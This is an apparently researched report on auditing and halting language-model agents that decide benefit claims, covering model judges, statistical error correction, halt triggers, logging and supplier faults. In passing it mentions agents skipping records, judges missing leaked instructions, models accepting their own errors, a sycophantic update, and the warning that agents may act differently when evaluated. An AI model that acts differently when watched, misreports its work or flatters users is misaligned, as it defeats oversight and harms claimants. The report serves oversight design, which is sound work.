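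Asking staff would have been misleading too. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. The tool may really have helped some of them. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with it. Without the tool, their work had been weaker than their colleagues'. This fits the idea that such tools help less experienced staff, but two people are too few to establish it.

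The trial also gives some evidence that officials won't approve whatever a model writes. Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. Adjudicators might edit less carefully, though, if they had a backlog and nobody was watching.

Rankings don't produce an error rate, which is a serious drawback for an audit. A reviewer can prefer one of two questionnaires even though both leave out the question that would decide the claim. Rankings work well for choosing between tools or working methods. To decide whether an agent is safe to keep running, an agency also needs yes-or-no questions on matters the law settles, such as whether the claimant had a chance to answer the employer's account.

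### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A yes-or-no score can also mislead if it covers only the part of the task that is easy to score. For *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on a proposed federal rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits. The models recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was.

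The models agreed with a human reader 93% to 96% of the time on whether a comment expressed support or opposition. But when they described the main argument in their own words, all four gave the same one for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. When the researchers gave the models 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed, all four chose the same argument for 29.9% of comments, and their accuracy ranged from 41% to 70%. Mistral Medium had scored highest on support or opposition in the first test but had the lowest accuracy on arguments in the second, so an agency that chose a model by its support-or-opposition score would have chosen the least accurate one for identifying arguments.

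Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because one comment can make several arguments. The accuracy figures also rest on a single reading of 150 comments, and readings are not very stable. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a human annotator changed 21 of their own labels after seeing what the models had written. Najera and colleagues argue that agencies should have a person read any comment the models disagree on.

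Eligibility for a benefit is a more settled question than the main subject of a comment, but an agent can correctly refuse a claim and still give the wrong reason. For example, it might tell a claimant that she quit without good cause when she is actually ineligible because her earnings were too low. She would then spend her appeal gathering evidence about why she left. An auditor who checked only the outcome would pass the decision.

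The annotator's revisions are another reason for auditors, like referees, to record their own decision before they read the model's. Sending auditors the files on which several models disagree is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it can't replace a random sample, because models sometimes make the same mistake.

### Model judges

At an hour a file, one auditor would need about 40 weeks to read 1,475 files, so agencies have a strong incentive to give the job to a model judge. This second language model could read every decision instead of a sample, but it also makes mistakes. Its *sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right decisions it doesn't flag.

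Suppose 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It will flag 320 of the wrong decisions and miss 80. It will also flag 5% of the 9,600 correct decisions, or 480. That makes 800 flags, or 8% of all decisions, twice the true error rate of 4%.

An agency that knows how often the judge errs can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

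True error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.75, which gives the correct 4%.

Without the correction, an agency could easily underestimate a change in the error rate. If the true rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the share of cases this judge flagged would rise only from 8% to 11%. At the 85% error rate of Michigan's computer-made fraud findings, the judge would flag only about 69%.

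The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity, because most decisions are correct and even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags. With 8% of decisions flagged, a specificity of 0.93 would imply a true error rate of 1.4%, while 0.97 would imply 6.5%. To measure a specificity of 0.95 to within two percentage points, people would have to check the judge on about 450 correct decisions.

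The best model judges are roughly as reliable as people on some tasks. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The judge in the example would score 87.5%. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% and people scored 94.5%. On the much longer coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. Stronger models have come out since.

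An overall score can hide a weakness, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on the coding logs but only 72.1% on questions about the agent's use of tools, which an auditor of casework would need to check. Peng and colleagues illustrate one kind of mistake, in which an assistant rightly refuses to reveal a password-like key but reveals a confidential instruction while explaining why. The judge detects the refusal and passes the answer despite the leak.

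### Combining human and machine scores

A language-model judge still needs human readers to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Those readers could instead estimate the error rate directly from a random sample of the agent's decisions. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if 4% of decisions are wrong, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.97 on both to give a more precise estimate than the human readers would alone. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier set.

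A more efficient method is *prediction-powered inference*. The judge scores every case, people score a small random sample of the same cases, and the agency uses the judge to adjust for luck in the sample:

Estimate = human error rate + λ × (judge's flagged rate in all cases − judge's flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose people read 500 files and find 21 wrong, which is 4.2%. The judge flagged 8.4% of those 500 files but only 8.0% of the whole caseload. The sample therefore probably contains slightly more than its share of wrong decisions, so the estimate should come down by the 0.4-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. For this judge the best λ is about 0.39, which gives 4.2% − 0.39 × 0.4%, or about 4.0%.

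The original version sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. The choice matters a great deal here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to the same judge and a 4% error rate, assuming that the judge scores a very large number of cases and people read a random sample.

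| Method | Files people must read to get within one percentage point |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1,475 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 3,550 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2,090 |
| PPI++, best λ | 1,040 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge require people to read more files than they would without it. The third, PPI++, reduces the reading by about 30%. A better judge would reduce it much further. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, people would need to read only about 370 files.

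The older formula has one practical advantage. Lee and colleagues point out that an agency can measure a judge once and keep using the result as the agent's error rate changes, provided that the judge still catches the same share of errors and wrongly flags the same share of correct cases. Prediction-powered inference needs human scores from the period the agency is measuring.

That proviso can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, reusing measurements of judge quality across the two models made the better model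 look worse than the other, with apparently high confidence.

An agency that replaced the model behind its agent but kept the old measurements could make the same mistake and go back to the worse model. Having people score a fresh sample after each change would be safer. With PPI++, the estimate from that sample is right on average even if the judge is poor, and the agency loses only the reading time that a better judge would have saved.

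### When the judge shares the agent's errors

Reusing old measurements is most dangerous when the judge and the agent make the same mistake. Suppose a new prompt causes the agent to misapply a rule in a further 4% of cases, doubling its true error rate to 8%, and the judge misapplies the rule in the same way. The judge will flag only 5% of the new errors, the same rate at which it flags correct decisions. The share of all decisions it flags will therefore stay at 8%, and the correction formula will still estimate a 4% error rate. Human readers who scored 500 random files would find about 40 wrong decisions, up from about 20 before the new prompt.

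The risk is greatest when a model grades its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. The researchers then had every model check wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting its own mistakes were 2.3 to 8.5 times its odds of accepting the others'. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' mistakes would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

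Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the problem again did little good, because the new answer repeated the original error, or was compatible with it, 79% of the time. Larger models working on text may do better, but an agency can avoid much of the problem by using a different model as the judge.

Choosing a different model or using a panel of judges does not remove shared errors, though. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers. The three were 91% to 93% accurate, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the paper's measure, they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. The nine-judge panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000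 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

Weaker judges can add independence that another strong judge would not, without making the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. They recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples that people have already checked. Human auditors at an agency should therefore keep reading some of the files that every judge has passed.

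### Checking the flagged cases first

A judge is often more useful for finding wrong decisions than for counting them. In the earlier example, 320 of the 800 flagged decisions (40%) were wrong, so staff who read flagged files would find ten times as many errors per file as staff who read at random. If they read the files before the decisions go out, they can also correct the errors before anyone is harmed.

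Chohlas-Wood simulated this kind of checking for SNAP in November 2026. From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits, which for some could mean hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Many states already use statistical models to find cases likely to contain an error, so that experienced staff can check them before payment. But a reviewer who has only a risk score does not know where in the file to look. A language model could compare the documents with what the caseworker entered and point to a specific discrepancy.

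The simulation did not test a real language model. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded in the 2024 fiscal year and assumed that the model would flag 80% of those that were visible in the file. Income that a household never reported would stay invisible. The other main assumptions were:

| | Checking a language model's flag | Searching one part of a file without a flag |
|---|---|---|
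| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 80% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 80% | Not applicable |

Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above 6%. Checking only the language model's flags brought 19 of them below 6%, and searching files in order of risk brought 25 below it. The best method, which brought 26 below 6%, was to check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags. Where this combined method and searching by risk alone both reached the target, searching by risk alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

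The language model helped some states much more than others. In California, checking its flags alone brought the state below 6% and took about a tenth of the staff time that searching by risk required. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags before they reached the target, because too many errors left no trace in the file.

Much of the saving depends on the assumptions. On these figures, staff spend about eight minutes checking flags for each error they correct. Searching without a flag takes 20 minutes per correction even if every part of the file they search contains an error, and most parts do not. Chohlas-Wood varied many of the assumptions, and the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. For example, when ordinary searches corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%, searching by risk alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method, down from seven times.

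But the simulation did not separately vary the share of flags that point to real errors, and this may be the hardest assumption to meet. If 4% of decisions were wrong and a judge caught 80% of them, it would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of the correct decisions for at least 80% of its flags to be real. With the 5% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, 40% would be real, and each correction would take about 16 minutes. The simulation also left out the cost of building the system and used hindsight to pick the best parts of the file to search. A state could test the most important assumption cheaply by running a language model on a few hundred files that auditors have already checked and counting how many of its flags are real.

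Even if the savings are real, they apply only to people already receiving SNAP. The data include no households that were denied benefits, so the simulation cannot show whether the same checks would help people a state had wrongly turned away.

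## Halt triggers: which signals stop the system in time

An audit that finds wrong decisions does not help the next claimant unless somebody stops the system. A halt trigger is a rule, set in advance, for when to do so. It needs a signal to monitor, an alarm threshold, and a person or mechanism with the authority to stop the system. There is a delay because the signal usually changes some time after the fault begins.

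An agency might stop sending debt notices if judges overturn more than half of the appealed decisions in a month. The signal is the share overturned, and the threshold is half. The delay is the time an appeal takes to reach a judge, plus up to a month of counting. This rule doesn't specify who has the authority to stop the notices. If only a committee that meets quarterly can do so, like the one Nevada planned for its appeals tool, up to three more months can pass after the threshold is crossed.

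The State of Oklahoma uses the term "intervention owner" for the person or team that may pause, disable or roll back an agent. Agencies have to name one only where the agent's autonomy, data and risks call for it, but before deploying any agent, they must write down how to switch it off. If the official accountable for an agent leaves and nobody has clearly taken over, the agency must suspend the agent. The Government of Canada gives similar advice and says the off switch should be outside the agent.

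A halt trigger can respond to a change from normal or to a fixed limit. A change-based trigger would have been useless in Michigan and Australia, because both systems were wrong from their first day and had no better period to compare with. A new system therefore needs a fixed limit as well. In Michigan, staff upheld only 8% of the first fraud findings they pulled back from the appeals queue, so a rule to halt when fewer than half of findings were upheld would probably have tripped once judges had ruled on a few dozen cases.

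### Signals built for rule engines

Agencies that run rule engines can watch for jumps in denials or overturned appeals, or for impossible amounts. A language model's faults may show up in any of these signals, but less reliably.

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a week and normally refuses 30% of them. Chance alone moves that share by about half a percentage point from week to week. If a new rule refuses the 4% of claimants who leave the course field blank, the share refused will rise to nearly 33%. An alarm on that share would catch the rise in the first week.

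A language model that misread a law in one direction would show up in the same way. But a model that has become less careful may wrongly approve people as well as wrongly refuse them. If a new prompt adds 200 wrong refusals and 200 wrong approvals a week, it changes 4% of all decisions, but the share refused stays at 30%. That share can even fall while claimants are worse off, if the agent keeps asking for more evidence and leaves their claims unfinished. Tracking refusals and unfinished claims separately for each type of claim would reveal some of these faults, but would also create more chances for a false alarm.

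Impossible amounts are a good sign of a broken data import. Ordinary software can reject a negative income or a payment above the legal maximum, whatever kind of system produced it. A language model's mistakes are often more plausible, and a range check will not catch $1,580 on a payslip misread as $1,850. Repeated values may be a better signal. A simple check for identical amounts would have flagged the output of the DOGE tool that valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each.

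### How long an appeals alarm takes

Overturned appeals are a more direct signal of error, because a judge has looked at each case. Suppose judges hear 200 appeals a week and normally overturn the agency's decision in 5% of them, or ten. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 1.54%

An alarm set three standard deviations above normal sounds at about 9.6%, which in practice means 20 overturned decisions in a week.

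| True overturn rate | Chance that the alarm sounds in a given week | Average wait for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (nothing has changed) | 0.3% | 7 years |
| 7% | 7% | 14 weeks |
| 10% | 53% | 2 weeks |
| 15% | 98% | 1 week |

A rule fault that raises the rate to 15% will almost certainly trip the alarm in the first week. Scattered errors that raise it to 7% will take about 14 weeks on average to trip the alarm, and have a 15% chance of going unnoticed for six months.

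Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations, or 17 overturned decisions, would catch the scattered errors in about four weeks on average. It would also cause a false alarm about once every ten months. That is acceptable if the lower alarm only leads staff to read extra files, while the higher one stops the system.

The table is too optimistic if outcomes in the same week are correlated, perhaps because one lenient judge heard many of the cases. With a correlation of only 0.01, the weekly rate would vary 1.7 times as much, and the alarm at 9.6% would go off by chance roughly twice a year. If the agency raised the threshold to 13% to avoid this, a fault that lifted the rate to 15% would have only about a 70% chance of setting off the alarm in the first week.

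Appeals also take time to reach a judge, and the waits in the table start only when judges begin hearing appeals against decisions made after the fault began. If appeals take four months to reach a hearing, the rule fault will run for about 18 weeks before the alarm sounds, and the scattered errors for about 31 weeks. Under a volume cap of 1,000 decisions a week, the system could make about 18,000 decisions in the first case and 31,000 in the second. For the rule fault, nearly all the delay comes from the queue, so a more sensitive threshold would hardly help. The agency could instead count appeals when people file them, though a rise in filings doesn't show whether the decisions were wrong.

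Many of the people an agency wrongs never appeal, which weakens the signal further. Suppose a fault wrongly refuses 100 people a week and one in ten of them appeals. Even if all ten win, the alarm has about a 50% chance of sounding in any week. If one in fifty appeals, the chance falls to about 2%. A fault that mainly hurts people who struggle with paperwork could therefore run for a very long time, since they may be the least likely to appeal.

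A random audit doesn't have this weakness. Staff can usually detect a doubling of the error rate from 4% to 8% by reading 200 files, which takes four working weeks at ten files a day. An agency with a language-model agent should therefore base its main quality trigger on audit results and keep the appeals alarm as a backup for large faults.

### Triggers that watch actions

An agency can avoid most of the delay by monitoring what an agent does instead of checking whether its decisions are right. Ordinary software can log every query, email and change to a record as it happens. If an agent has no permission to close claims, the agency can halt it the first time it tries to close one, without waiting for a pattern.

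Oklahoma's standard relies heavily on triggers of this kind. At level 3 or above, where agents carry out actions themselves, the hosting platform must be able to suspend an agent automatically when a defined trigger trips. These agents also need continuous monitoring, with automated detection of unusual behaviour and real-time alerts. If the monitoring is missing, the agency must suspend the agent until the monitoring is working. The standard doesn't list the triggers, so a careless agency could define very few.

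A missing log can also trigger a halt. Oklahoma requires agencies to keep logs where the agent cannot modify them. For agents that handle benefits, payments or official records, the logs must be detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct and replay each consequential action. Because a language model may not repeat its result on replay, the log has to preserve what the model originally received and produced. If a decision lacks those entries, the agency can pause the agent at once, because nobody will be able to audit that decision properly later.

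Oklahoma also requires agents at every level to fail safe, which means stopping and referring the matter to a person when they meet an undefined condition, a conflict over their boundaries or a suspected integrity failure. In the warehouse worker's claim, the search of approved courses might return no exact match. If ordinary software compares the names, it can stop the claim before the agent accepts the near match. The rule is much weaker if the agency relies on the model to recognise an undefined condition, because a model that treats the two names as the same course will not refer the claim.

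Read literally, the fail-safe rule would require shutting down the whole agent over one odd claim. An agency with thousands of claims would do better to stop only that claim, and to stop the agent if odd claims suddenly became common.

A hypothetical case from the Government of Canada shows how a halt trigger might contain a fault that permissions alone would not prevent. In it, a ticketing agent's drafts set off automatic ticket closures. In the version with good safeguards, the agent pauses and alerts staff as soon as its work sets off a closure. Staff also have a one-click stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets, so they can quickly restore service for those affected.

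This works only if the trigger watches the ticket's status, because the ticketing system's own settings can close the ticket, and an alarm that checked only the agent's commands would not sound. The guide also suggests recording the time to pause, the time to fix and the number of cases affected. Before launch, an agency could measure the time to pause by giving the agent a test ticket that the system will close.

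Action triggers can detect skipped steps but not a misread statute, because an agent that wrongly refuses a claim may take the same steps as one that rightly refuses it. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked agents to summarise public-service files, the agents left the records unopened in half the runs. A log of opened files would have shown this immediately. A fixed rule could block any recommendation on an unemployment claim until the agent has opened the employer's reply, although opening a document does not guarantee that the agent uses it correctly.

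The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote in May 2026, recommends a similar comparison. It calls for several independent monitors to check an agent's reports against the system's logs, and for alarms when an agent's stated intentions do not match its behaviour. An agent that reported checking the claimant's wages without querying the wage database would set off such an alarm.

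### Changes the agency did not make

An agent can get worse even if the agency changes nothing. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded answers from its Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A server misconfiguration corrupted output from three models, two of them for four days and the third for nine. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

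The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the company's engineers could examine. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, and detailed user reports helped the company find the faults.

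Fixing the model version in a contract would not have protected an agency, because the faults were in the systems that ran the models. The bug could also affect more than 16% of an agency's claims, because its agent may send many requests about one claim. If each of ten requests had an independent 16% chance of hitting the bug, more than 80% of claims would include at least one affected request. If all ten went to the same server, the share of affected claims would stay at 16%.

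Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time because of changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes that affected its coding tool, its office assistant and a kit for building agents:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
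| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction limited most final answers to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes did not affect the API, through which other organisations' software sends requests directly to the model. An agency that used only the API would have avoided the problems, but one that had built its agent with Anthropic's kit might have had them. Each change affected a different group of requests on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

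The bug with idle sessions would have been particularly bad for casework. An agent might finish an uncontested claim in one session, but a contested one can wait days for the employer's reply. When the agent resumed, it would keep losing its reasons for earlier steps. Mistakes would be concentrated in disputed claims, and a test that ran simple files without a pause would miss them. Anthropic's human reviewers and automated tests also missed the bug, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

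The appeals alarm would probably have missed these changes. They lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, while the alarm takes an average of 14 weeks to detect a rise from 5% to 7%, counted from when the appeals reach a judge. By then the supplier would have fixed the fault, but the wrong decisions would still stand. An agency therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to report the dates of a fault and the requests it affected, so that staff know which cases to recheck.

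Supplier announcements help only when the supplier knows that a model has got worse. Before OpenAI released an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too inclined to agree with users, the company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI later withdrew the update. Even an improvement can make a trigger unreliable, since an agent that refuses fewer people after an update needs a new baseline. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced changes to make that model more reliable with facts, but the model's name stayed the same, so an agency that tracked only model names would not notice the change.

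An agency could also treat a supplier's fault notice as a trigger. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) alerted API customers to a possible fault on 27 October. Eight minutes after the first notice, the company had not specified whether answers were worse or only slower. Holding new decisions for an hour or two would be a precaution that causes little disruption. But notices can come late. In 2025, Anthropic opened its incident notice in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began.

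The agency can get a faster signal by keeping a set of closed cases with known correct results and running them through the live agent every day. Software can score the outcomes, so nobody has to read the files. If the error rate rose from 4% to 8%, the agency would notice on about four days in five with a set of 200 cases. It might also get a false alarm every few weeks, so staff should repeat the run before they stop the agent.

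The test cases need to resemble real work closely, since Anthropic's evaluations missed both sets of faults. The agency should run them at different hours, because the 2025 routing error was much worse at some times than at others. It should also leave some cases idle overnight between steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a test claim should look like any other claim. The test setup must prevent the agent from sending real letters or payments.

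### What official guidance asks agencies to monitor

The Australian Government published an addendum on agents to its AI technical standard in June 2026. It requires agencies to continuously monitor each agent, its surroundings and the system as a whole. It suggests, but does not require, watching for drift from the agent's goals, actions outside its permissions, unexpected outputs, failed tool calls and changes in the agent's environment. The monitoring criteria set no thresholds. They also don't mention refusals or overturned appeals, so an agency could follow every suggestion without counting how many people its agent had wrongly refused.

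One of the more technical suggestions is to set alerts for high processor use, slow responses and high use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. These alerts may help find quality problems. Token use might have revealed all three of Anthropic's changes in 2026. The company believes the bug with idle sessions made customers use up their allowances faster, while less reasoning and shorter answers would normally reduce tokens per task. An agency should therefore watch for unusually low use as well. An agent that suddenly uses half as many tokens on each claim may have stopped reading the whole file.

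The addendum also recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with the rules. It may recommend responses to incidents or carry them out automatically. The addendum suggests that the tower also keep each agent on the best available model for performance, cost and quality. Switching models could undermine the triggers, because every change makes the old baselines unreliable.

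The joint cybersecurity guidance recommends that unusual behaviour trigger an alert or a pause, and that agencies set up rules to reduce an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Reducing permissions is a sensible response to weak evidence. For example, an agent might lose the power to send debt notices but keep summarising files. This would protect people from wrongful demands and leave fewer cases waiting than stopping the agent completely.

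The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, that their logs are huge and repetitive, and that the thresholds for their decisions are often blurred. An attacker who takes over a trusted agent can also leave logs that look legitimate. They therefore advise organisations in their guidance to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Deciding whether someone gets the money they need for rent is not such a task, so an agency that followed the advice would not let an agent decide benefit claims, however good its halt triggers were.

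## After a stop: the waiting cases and the wrong decisions

Stopping a faulty system protects future claimants, but it doesn't help people whose claims it has already decided wrongly. The agency has to find and correct those decisions while also deciding the claims the system would have handled, and new ones keep arriving. The same caseworkers usually do both jobs.

### Correcting a rule and running it again

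With a rule engine, staff correct the faulty rule, run it again on the stored records and list everyone whose result changes. The engine always gives the same result for the same facts, so only the correction can change a result, and everyone on the list was affected by the fault.

An agency that can list the affected cases may still have to review them individually. It could quickly list everyone it had refused over an empty course field, but staff would still have to read the letters. Michigan could list all of MiDAS's fraud findings, but no stored field showed whether a claimant had meant to cheat, and the agency reviewed about 63,000 findings. Rerunning cases also repeats any error that came from bad data.

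An agency can correct a language model's prompt and rerun the files too, but some results will change by chance. Suppose 3,000 of 30,000 files are difficult, and the agent gets each of them wrong on one run in five. If the agency reran every file without correcting anything, about 960 results would change, and in half of those the new result would be wrong.

### What it costs to reopen the files

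An agent capped at 1,000 decisions a week would make about 30,000 before an appeals alarm caught a modest rise in scattered errors. If 4% are wrong, that is 1,200 wrong decisions, and no database query will list them. Reopening every file at 20 minutes each would take:

30,000 × 20 minutes = 10,000 hours

Ten caseworkers on a 37-hour week would need 27 weeks to find the 1,200 errors, which is more than eight hours of work per error. If one faulty rule had caused the same errors, staff could list the affected files and check them in 400 hours.

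A 20-minute check may also be too short. By Lijo's formula, it misses about 2% of errors that take five minutes to find on average, but 14% of errors that take ten. Deciding every case again, at an hour each, would take 30,000 hours.

Screening the files first can cut the work considerably. The table compares two screens, a model judge and reruns, with reopening every file, and assumes that staff catch every error in the files they open. The model judge, also used in the audit examples, flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. For the reruns, the table assumes that half the errors come from the 3,000 difficult files and that the agent repeats the other half on every run.

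| Files that staff reopen | Number | Staff hours | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30,000 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Those the judge flags | 2,400 | 800 | 960 | 240 |
| Those where most of five reruns contradict the original result | 704 | 235 | 565 | 635 |

Rerunning is the cheapest method, but it misses any error the agent makes consistently, such as misreading a statute. A judge can catch some of those errors, but it will tend to miss errors it shares with the agent and errors that depend on facts missing from the file.

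Once staff have dealt with the judge's flags, the other 27,600 files still contain 240 wrong decisions, and finding each one would take about 38 hours of reading. Few agencies would pay for that. They could instead read a random 300 of those files, which would turn up two or three errors on average. They could then pull any other files that seemed to share a cause with those errors.

Some faults also leave a trace in the agent's logs. If the search of approved courses times out, ordinary software can record it, and the agency can list every claim where that happened. Most decisions on the list may be right, but the list is much shorter than the whole caseload.

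### Limiting the harm before finding the errors

The Government of Canada's guide has two principles specific to agents, bounded autonomy and "recoverability". Recoverability means that staff can easily pause an agent and quickly return it to a safe and stable state. If an action cannot be fully undone, staff should have other remedies, such as withdrawing or adjusting a result or notifying the people affected. The guide also recommends legal reviews to identify tasks that an agent should do only if they can be fully undone.

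In the guide's ticketing example, staff can reopen every ticket that the agent closed. Benefit decisions are harder to undo because most are right, and reversing all 30,000 would take money from people who are entitled to it. But an agency can often pause a decision's effects before it knows whether the decision was wrong. On the day it stops an agent that sends debt notices, for example, it could suspend collection on all the notices. Some people who owe money would pay later, but nobody would lose wages to a wrong notice during the review.

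Doing the same for refusals costs more. If the agent refused 30% of the 30,000 claims and 4% of those refusals were wrong, provisionally paying everyone refused would mean supporting 25 people for each one the agent had wronged. Paying only the people whose refusals the judge flagged would mean supporting about five people for every two wronged. The agency would also have to either write off the money paid to people who turned out to be ineligible or send them debt notices.

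Writing to everyone to offer a review is even cheaper, but it has the same weakness as appeals, since many of the people wronged would never reply.

### What an agency has to log

A claimant who challenges a decision, or an investigator looking into a fault, needs to know what the agent received and did. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates the places where variation can enter an agent's work and describes how far each can be controlled or replayed. The table applies this scheme to a claim.

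| Source of variation | What the agency should keep | Can a rerun reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The text the model received | Full prompt, documents, list of tools and any stored memory | Yes |
| Results from databases and other tools | Every query and its result | Yes, if the rerun uses the recorded results |
| Random choice of words | Model version, settings and the seed, a number that fixes the random draws | Often |
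| Software that turns the model's text into actions | Software version, checks, retries and timeouts | Sometimes |
| The servers that run the model | Server software, chip type and batch sizes, if the agency runs them itself | Rarely on a supplier's servers |

The agency needs to keep the text of each document, not just a link to it, because guidance changes. It also needs to keep the results of each query, because a database may hold different wages a year later.

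Even a complete log may lack results that a replay needs. Suppose the agent originally searched the approved courses for "warehouse safety", but searches for "forklift licence" on the rerun. The log has no result for that search, and a live search might return a course that was not on the list at the time. Staff can work around this by replaying one step at a time. They give the model the recorded history up to a certain point, see what it does next, and then return to the original record for the following step. This shows where the agent might have acted differently, but not what would have happened afterwards.

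Oklahoma's standard lists what an agent's logs must capture where applicable, including the task, data sources, tools, actions and outputs. The list does not mention the model version, its settings or the wording of the documents. An agency could therefore record that the agent had opened an employer's reply without keeping what the reply said. The standard's stricter rule for benefits would require more than the list, because an outsider must be able to "reconstruct, replay and evaluate" each consequential action.

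To protect privacy, however, Canada's guide advises agencies to log the type of information an agent sends to a tool, and to keep the actual values only where oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. Replaying a decision requires the values, so an agency that decides benefits would have to rely on that exception.

Agencies also have to keep an agent's logs after they shut it down. Under the Australian Government standard, they should decommission the agent's data and memory and ensure that its logs are "properly removed or repurposed". If staff deleted the logs too early, a claimant with a pending appeal could lose the evidence. Canada's guide is safer because it directs agencies to archive the required records when they retire an agent.

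### Why identical runs can differ

Fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable. An agency can also remove the draws by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Neither setting guarantees the same answer each time on a supplier's servers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows how this happens. The lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

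The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register beside the huge number. A language model's scores come from vast numbers of additions. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. So the same prompt can get slightly different scores when the server is busy, and the difference is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

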